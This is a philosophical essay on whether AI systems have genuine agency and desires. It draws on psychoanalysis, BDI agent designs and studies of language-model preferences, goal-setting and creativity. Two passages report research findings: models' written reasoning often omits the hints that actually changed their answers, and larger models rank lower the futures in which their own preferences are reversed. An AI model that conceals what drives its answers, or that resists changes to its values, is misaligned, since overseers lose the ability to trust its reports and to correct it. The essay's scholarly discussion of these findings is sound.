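One difficulty is that compression seems to be the opposite of what Lear has in mind, though the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Lear says that people "make more meaning than they know what to do with", a remark that Branch quotes and dismisses as vapid. A person who compresses ends up with less to remember, whereas Mr R looks at a doctor in a chair and adds a violent father. But seeing every older man as your father also saves effort, because you apply one old pattern to many new people, although it makes you less accurate about them.

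Wojtowicz and colleagues expect mistakes of that kind. They argue that the drive aims mainly at accurate predictions, but that two other factors interfere. People also want beliefs that feel good, and their limited computing power makes them consider one interpretation at a time, much as we see the well-known drawing as a duck or a rabbit but never both at once. Together these factors can lead someone to accept a conspiracy theory, which explains a lot with very little and may be pleasant to believe. A program that had to balance the same aims would presumably make similar mistakes.

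Irene is a harder case for them. She acted out her mother's death again and again, which gave her no pleasure and apparently no new understanding. Lear would see a mind disrupting itself to no purpose. But Janet thought that patients like her repeat such scenes because they are still trying to adapt to what happened. After several months of treatment, Irene slowly began to tell him the story of the night her mother died, with the feelings that belonged to it. If Janet was right, her restlessness was a drive to make sense of something she couldn't yet put into words.

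## What today's AI agents show

Philosophers worked out most of these arguments with small or imaginary machines in mind. The language agents people now use to write software and do research are much larger and run on language models instead of theorem provers. Objections to McCarthy's airport program, and defences of it, may therefore not apply to them.

### How a language agent takes a step

A language agent consists of a language model and some ordinary code, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness puts together a text for the model to continue, runs any command the model writes, and adds the result to the text. The program looks roughly like this:

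```
text := instructions + task
repeat
    output := model(text)
    if output contains a command:
        result := run(command)
        text   := text + output + result
    else:
        return output
```

*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) explains that the model usually writes some "reasoning" and then a command, producing both by predicting what is likely to come next. The loop ends when the model writes something without a command.

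Suppose a man at his desk asks such an agent to get him to the airport. The model might write that he should walk to his car and drive, which looks like the conclusion of McCarthy's proof. But if "car" has a probability of 70% at the crucial point and "taxi" has 30%, the agent will send him to his car on about seven runs in ten and call a taxi on the others. Whether premises imply a conclusion doesn't vary from run to run. If a programmer made the agent always pick the likeliest fragment, it would give the same answer every time, but the text still wouldn't imply that answer.

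A language agent also stores information differently. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, compare language models with the knowledge-based systems of the 1980s, which had one operation for telling them facts and another for asking them questions. If someone told such a system that rain was forecast, it added that sentence to its store and reasoned from it afterwards. A language model has no operation for adding facts in this way. If a user types that Google has a new chief executive, the model can use this in the same conversation, but not in the next user's. To change the model itself, developers have to retrain at least part of it.

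So it isn't obvious where a language agent's belief about the car would be stored. It could be in the text, in a memory file that the harness searches, or, for facts common in the training data, in the model's numerical weights. These can conflict. If the file lists the car as at home and a later message mentions a tow truck, both entries may stay unchanged. The model will probably write something sensible about the tow truck, but no rule guarantees that it will.

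The written reasoning also may not be what produces the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, put hints about the answers into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. When a model leaves out the hint, the reason it gives makes sense of its answer but probably didn't cause it, like the motive that Davidson's poisoner had but didn't act on. A deductive agent avoids this problem because its proof produces its instruction.

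### A language model inside a BDI design

Engineers can also use a language model for some or all of the steps in a BDI agent's cycle.

| Step | Classic BDI program | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Updating beliefs | Records sensor reports in a fixed vocabulary | Turns ordinary sentences into entries |
| Finding options | Looks up recipes in a plan library | Writes plans for situations that nobody foresaw |
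| Choosing | Applies a rule, such as taking the cheapest option | Compares the options in words |
| Reconsidering | Checks a list of conditions | Judges whether the news matters |

Suppose the repair robot Rosie arrives to replace a picture tube and finds a note on the terminal: "Screen's fine, I turned it down for the film." The classic Rosie can't use the note. A language model could play a modest part by turning it into `contrast(low)`, and the rest of the program would run as before. ChatBDI, which Andrea Gatti and colleagues presented in 2025, uses a language model in a similar way, to translate between people's sentences and the formal messages of BDI agents.

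If the model also writes the plans, the robot can handle more situations, but it loses the guarantee that came with the library, whose recipes at least worked in the situations their designer had in mind. The model may write a plan that uses a spare tube nobody has. The designer can add a theorem prover that checks each plan against the stored facts before Rosie adopts it. The program would then use deduction to reject bad plans, but would still need something else to produce good ones.

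The BDI cycle can also help the language model keep to its intentions. In an agent built on a language model alone, an intention is only a sentence earlier in the text, and the model may drift from it as the text gets longer. A BDI program stores the intention separately and has explicit conditions for dropping it, which is closer to what Bratman meant by an intention.

The program can still treat its `desires` as fixed, however fluent the model is. A designer could let the model add its own desires, but whether these would be new ends depends on how the model generates them.

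### Which objections no longer apply

Language agents clearly don't believe everything their beliefs imply, so logical omniscience is not a problem for them. Their problem is the opposite one, that they miss even simple implications. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, for example. When they gave it the parent and asked for the famous child, it was right only 33% of the time, even though the two facts are almost the same.

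Contradictions are also less of a problem for language agents. A language model that reads both `dead(father)` and its negation doesn't conclude something unrelated, such as that the car is on the moon. Searle's argument that practical reason has no deductive logic doesn't apply to language agents either, because they don't rely on one. Nobody has to choose the word "at" for them or tell them that a car won't fit beside a desk, since they have learned a great deal of such information from text.

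The remaining objections concern meaning, whether anything matters to the machine, and where its goals come from. The Chinese room argument was meant to apply to any program. Under Millikan's theory, the case that a trained model's states have meaning is stronger than the case for McCarthy's program, but still incomplete.

None of this supports the claim that deducing the consequences of beliefs and desires is enough for genuine agency. If language agents turned out to act and understand in their own right, that would show that some kind of computation is enough, but the computation need not be deduction.

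### Do language models have stable desires?

If a woman wants to live by the sea, we expect many of her choices to reflect that desire, and we expect her answer to stay the same when we reword the question. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models for something like this consistency. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, then looked for a set of numbers that would account for all the choices.

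In their model, each outcome *x* has an average utility μ and a variance σ², because the same model may answer differently on different occasions. The probability that it chooses *x* over *y* is

```
P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )
```

where Φ is the function that gives the area under a bell curve to the left of a point. Suppose the parrot has an average of 1.0, some other outcome has 0.2, and both variances are 0.5. The difference is 0.8, the square root is 1, and the model should choose the parrot about 79% of the time. If one set of numbers predicts most of a model's choices, its preferences are coherent.

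Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences. A system that answered at random would prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, or the reverse, in a quarter of all triples. In the largest models, the probability of such a cycle was below 1%. In 20 invented scenarios, larger models also tended to value a situation as a means, according to the outcomes it was likely to lead to. This effect disappeared when the probabilities in the scenario were unrealistic. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

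"Utility Engineering" concludes that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". Coherence alone doesn't show this, since a dictionary also puts all its words in a consistent order but doesn't want anything. One of the paper's own experiments gives a better reason for doubt. A language model simulated more than 30 politicians and other political entities, and the researchers worked out utilities for these in the same way. Nobody thinks the model has all those politicians' desires. The method measures the preferences of whatever character the model is answering as, and it can't show whether the ordinary assistant is just another character.

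The preferences a model expresses also depend on the form of the question. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked the same model to compare lives in 11 countries. When they gave it four answers to choose from, none of them neutral, it favoured some countries over others. When they added "no preference" as a fifth, it chose that for every pair.

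We could take this to mean that GPT-4o has no such preference, or that it has one and has learned to deny it. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model might deny the bias if asked outright, as a prejudiced person might. But a shopper who has to choose between two identical tins will also pick one, perhaps usually the one on the left, without wanting it more than the other. Some evidence suggests that models behave like the shopper. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) both examine how an option's position affects the choice, and the second paper finds the effect concentrated in choices between options with similar utilities.

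Presenting the options in both orders can still hide a model's position bias. A model that always answered "A" would choose each option half the time, and so would appear to have weighed them and found them equal. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) therefore treats models that are stuck on one position separately. It also repeated 18 dilemmas in English with eight models. Switching to English changed the values the models appeared to hold, although the difference between two of Anthropic's models stayed in the same direction.

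Khan and colleagues found similar shifts with five models and 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the surveys. Requiring a model to explain itself before comparing two job applicants' cover letters also produced some large changes. These results make it risky to infer a model's desires from one kind of question. They don't show that models have no preferences at all, since people are also sensitive to how a question is put.

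Another weakness is that a model gives up nothing by stating a preference. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which 20 models from ten companies had to carry out the tasks they chose. The models had similar preferences over questions and kinds of work, and many of these preferences were "emergent", in that the models' training objectives don't easily explain them. Choices that a model has to carry out are better evidence of desire than stated preferences, since a desire is supposed to lead to action.

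Other results suggest the opposite. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities by much the same method as Mazeika and colleagues, typically from about 9,100 forced choices for each model and subject. It reports a gap between these utilities and what the models do. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work that found substantial differences between stated and revealed preferences. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that a model's preferences change with the setting in which people use it.

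Models seem to have fairly stable tendencies to choose some things over others as long as conditions stay the same. That may be enough for desire on the more permissive theories that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss. It also means that a machine can have something like a preference without anyone writing `want` into it. But the woman who wants to live by the sea would still want to if we asked her in French, and the evidence is mixed on whether models' preferences are that robust.

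Mazeika and colleagues also asked how models rank futures in which their own preferences have been reversed. The tendency to rank a future lower when it reversed a strong preference increased with model size. This resembles Frankfurt's desires about desires, but the rankings concern which preferences the model will have, whereas Frankfurt's test is about which desire moves someone to act. Mazeika and colleagues add that their results don't show that current models actively resist such changes.

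### Agents left without a task

When a model expresses a preference between two outcomes that a researcher describes, it is still answering a question. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) instead built a harness that kept calling a model without giving it a task, and let it keep a memory and respond to its own earlier output. He ran it 18 times with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google.

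Some agents carried out projects lasting many cycles, some investigated their own thought processes, and some developed theories about their own nature. What they did depended heavily on the model, and some models chose the same kind of activity on every run.

Nobody gave these agents their projects, so the projects were new ends in at least a weak sense. But the agents didn't choose to be active, because the harness called the model again at the end of each cycle whether or not there was anything to do. Their choice of subject may not be very surprising, because language models have learned from a great deal of writing about what an artificial mind might think about if left alone, and a model that continues such a text will write about its own nature.

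Sticking with a project for many cycles is more interesting, because Cohen and Levesque make persistence part of intention. A useful further test would be to interrupt an agent halfway through a project, offer it something easier, and see whether it goes back. A person who has adopted a goal usually goes back to it. An agent that just continues whatever is in its text would go back only if the old project was still prominent there, and a researcher could vary how prominent it is.

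*Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, suggests that models' output is less varied than it seems from a single conversation. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. In one test, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and most of the answers described time as either a river or a weaver. They also had models answer a set of such requests 50 times each, with settings that encourage variety. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Different models' answers were also very alike, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82.

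The prompt "Write a metaphor about time" gave the models an end, so this experiment couldn't have shown them forming ends of their own. But the prompt is vague, and the models had to make it more specific, as the woman with a free Friday did with "a good evening". She could consider her friend's illness and her memories of earlier concerts. A model answering a single request has no such history, and it apparently defaults to a common answer. An agent with a long memory might do better, but this experiment didn't test one.

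A desire can be someone's own even if everyone shares it, as with thirst. But if models agree because they learned from much the same text, as Mazeika and colleagues suspect about models' utilities, their agreement is better evidence about the text than about the models.

### Theorems and formulas

AI has had some of its most striking successes in mathematics. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that one of its language models had scored high enough for a gold medal at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems.

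People had already solved those problems, but language models have also found something new. Franceschelli and Musolesi report that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 derived a new result in theoretical physics. It simplified some expressions, spotted a pattern behind them and proposed a general formula. Another version of the model reached the same formula and proved it.

Some systems also write proofs that a computer can check step by step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three problems from the 2024 Olympiad, does this in a formal language called Lean.

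The work is divided here much as it is in the BDI design with a theorem prover. A Lean checker is almost a pure deducer. It never accepts an invalid step, but it doesn't suggest what to prove or how. The language model does suggest these things, and it doesn't find them by deduction, even though the proof it writes is a deduction. Together, these results are strong evidence that a machine can find new and difficult means to a given end. They don't show that it has adopted new ends, because what counts as proving a conjecture is fixed in advance. Deciding that a question is worth years of work would be closer to forming an end.

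### Systems that set their own goals

Some programs do decide what to work on next. Voyager, the Minecraft program that keeps a library of its skills, asks a language model to propose each new task based on what Voyager has already collected and learned. In 2023 Guanzhi Wang and colleagues reported that it found 63 different items in 160 rounds. When they replaced its chosen tasks with random ones, it found 93% fewer items. But the researchers' prompt set the overall goal of discovering as many different things as possible.

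Other researchers leave more of this to the program. In 2022 Cédric Colas and colleagues surveyed what they call autotelic agents, which represent, generate and pursue their own goals. One common method is to choose the goals on which the program is improving fastest. Suppose a robot has kept these records.

| Goal | Success rate earlier | Success rate now | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a door | 94% | 95% | 1 point |
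| Stacking blocks | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| Juggling | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The robot practises stacking blocks until it stops getting better at it, then moves on. By then it may have begun to improve at juggling, which its designer need not have foreseen.

These programs come closer to having new ends than anything that only proves a theorem. The designer doesn't choose the robot's goals by giving it a fixed criterion of improvement, just as the designer of the program that picked a career by best fit wouldn't have chosen law. But the robot juggles only to improve, and would stop once it was no longer getting better. A person who takes up juggling to improve her coordination may come to love it and carry on long after she has stopped improving.

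Franceschelli and Musolesi make a similar complaint about the curiosity that engineers build into such programs. They call it an approximate, synthetic version of intrinsic motivation, because real intrinsic motivation is an interest in the task itself. This seems right about the robot, but it may be fixable. A programmer could let each goal gain a little value of its own whenever the robot pursues it, so that after long enough the robot would keep pursuing the goal even without its original reason. Some human habits probably develop this way. But the value would come from repetition, and the robot wouldn't have discovered anything good in juggling, the way Katsafanas discovered the pleasures of running.

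In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) think agency depends on the system's own past. They hold that what an agent does must be "up to" it, as it is up to a cat whether to push a glass off the table. An agent's actions and goals always depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, what it can do, and its surroundings, and change these in turn. They don't require an agent to be alive or conscious. They argued that the language models of the time weren't yet agents, but that a design like Smallville's, in which each resident has its own memory, might become an agent if engineers combined it with modules for carrying out experiments.

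This is a reasonable requirement, and today's agents with long-term memory come closer to meeting it. But meeting it doesn't quite settle whether the ends are the system's own. Two copies of the robot would practise different things because their records differ, but both would still be serving the same criterion.

### The case against genuine agency

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have genuine agency of any grade. They argue that a bacterium has basic agency because it keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive, whereas AI systems only optimise for objectives people have programmed into them. They also say that language models rely on static data and can't learn from what happens to them.

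Some of this fits the evidence poorly. Nobody programmed GPT-4o to rank the lives of people from different nations, whether or not its answers reflect real preferences, and *AI Revealed Preferences* describes preferences that the training objectives don't easily explain. Szeider's agents had no task to optimise for. The point about learning is partly right. A language model's weights usually stay the same while people use it, but a language agent can write down what went wrong and read the note next time. Franceschelli and Musolesi reply that "the same, old LLM" still processes the note. That is true, but a person who can't form new memories can also learn from a diary she keeps.

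However, a preference isn't the system's own just because nobody programmed it. A cracked bell may sound a note its maker didn't intend, but the bell has no preference for that note. Formosa and colleagues have a stronger argument, based on self-government. They require an autonomous agent to set its own goals, choose among an adequate range of worthwhile options, and be able to examine and revise its values. They illustrate the second condition with Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit who can decide only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. He has a choice, but his options are too limited for him to be running his own life.

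Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems can't critically revise. The comparison is helpful, but it doesn't support everything they claim. A woman raised never to contradict her husband may not fully govern herself, but she still acts for reasons, and she is certainly an agent when she goes to the well for water. If AI systems were like her, they would have the basic agency that Formosa and colleagues deny them and lack only the more demanding kind.

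None of the experiments shows a system revising its values in the way they require. Szeider's agents examined their own thinking, but that isn't the same as giving up a standard because it turns out to be bad. A language model can easily write that it has given up a standard, so we would want to see its later choices change to fit the new one, including choices the text doesn't mention, and to see the change last after the text is gone. Most language agents can't make the change last without a memory file or retraining.

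Franceschelli and Musolesi give a more mixed verdict on creativity. They say language agents are already creative if judged by their products, which are new, surprising and valuable. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing style or field, and transforming the field so that people can think what they couldn't think before. Franceschelli and Musolesi think agents can do the first two but not the third. They regard GPT-5.2's formula as extending a pattern rather than breaking with one.

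Their main argument is that a probabilistic model of human language can't go beyond what human language already contains. Probability isn't enough to show this, because it makes unusual sentences unlikely but not impossible, and every transforming idea so far has been stated in some human language or notation. Further training can also make a model produce things that no human text made likely, as they briefly acknowledge. The sameness that Jiang and colleagues measured supports the conclusion better than this argument does. The mathematical results don't refute the conclusion, which already allows for models proving new theorems from established premises. A model that introduced a concept and changed which questions mathematicians ask would be a counterexample.

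Franceschelli and Musolesi also ask whether the process behind the product is creative, and they think agents fall short here. Agents lack intrinsic motivation, don't keep learning from experience, and aren't intentional agents. Their evidence for the last claim is that an agent can't refuse to respond. But a programmer could add a command for doing nothing, and that would hardly turn a non-agent into an agent. Franceschelli and Musolesi attribute all three gaps to a lack of consciousness, which they think intentionality requires. List denies that free will requires consciousness, and the behaviour of language agents couldn't settle that disagreement.

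Their point about motivation is the most serious, and the evidence mostly supports it. People set the Olympiad problems, and people supplied the criterion by which the other programs choose their own goals. Szeider's agents may be the one exception. Jaeger would say that no algorithm could be an exception, since only a living thing has goals of its own, but his argument leads to the same conclusion whatever the agents do. It is more informative to look for signs of interest in the task itself, such as returning to it after an interruption or continuing once the reward has stopped.

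### Building in a conflict

If Lear is right, a machine with better goals would still lack something, because a mind also interferes with itself. In *PsychoAgent*, Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues (2026) built a language agent with conflict in its design. They say they aren't testing psychoanalysis as a theory of mind, though they borrow some of its terms.

PsychoAgent plays a character and keeps two sets of memories, one for what happened and one for how it felt. Each emotional memory has a salience score from 0 to 1. Before the character speaks, the program picks the ten factual memories closest in meaning to the situation, then finds the 30 closest emotional memories and keeps the ten with the highest salience. A single language model, the controller, reads these 20 memories along with the character's beliefs and relationships, and decides what the character says and does.

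One character, Sara, is a teacher whose husband has forgotten to pay the electricity bill and says it isn't a big deal. As a child, she went through a power cut one winter and felt helpless while the adults argued about money. That memory has a salience of 0.98, so it reaches the controller, although an ordinary search for similar text might have missed it.

Amanlou and colleagues compared the full program with two simpler ones in three such stories. They had marked ten emotional memories in each story as critical to the conflict. The full program retrieved 93% of these on average, compared with 50% for a version that ignored salience and 67% for one with a single combined memory. Five people then rated 27 of the programs' responses without knowing which program produced them. The full program had the highest average rating, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

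The retrieval result is less impressive than it sounds. In Sara's story, the critical memories have saliences from 0.82 to 0.98, and none of the other 26 is above 0.78. A program that sorts by salience will put the critical memories at the top, provided they get through the first stage, which drops only six of the 36. The experiment shows that the sorting works, but the people who wrote the story had already decided what would trouble Sara.

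PsychoAgent also has something like dreams. At the end of each simulated day, a module mixes recent events with emotional memories into a symbolic story, which stays in memory for one more day. In a three-day trial, Sara later called the electricity problem "the current". Amanlou and colleagues compare this to a slip of the tongue but say it isn't evidence of a human unconscious process.

Lear would probably say that this is the wrong kind of conflict. Freud's patient Mr R leapt from the couch before he could consider whether Freud was dangerous, and what moved him didn't have enough structure to be a reason. Sara's childhood memory reaches the controller as a clear English sentence, alongside her belief that running a home is a shared responsibility, and the controller takes both into account. Sara's mind is less divided than even Davidson's divided mind, in which one part can act on another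 without giving it a reason. A therapist might be pleased if a patient could state her conflicts this clearly, because the patient could then think about them.

An engineer could make PsychoAgent more like Mr R by letting a highly salient memory trigger an action before the controller has read anything, and by keeping that memory out of the controller's text. Sara might then walk out of the kitchen when her husband says "not a big deal", and the controller would have to make up an explanation afterwards. The program would sometimes act without a reason, but its history would explain the action. It would be a more elaborate version of the robot that backs away from closing doors and would share its weakness, because nothing happens to PsychoAgent if the bill stays unpaid, whereas Mr R was afraid that someone would hit him.
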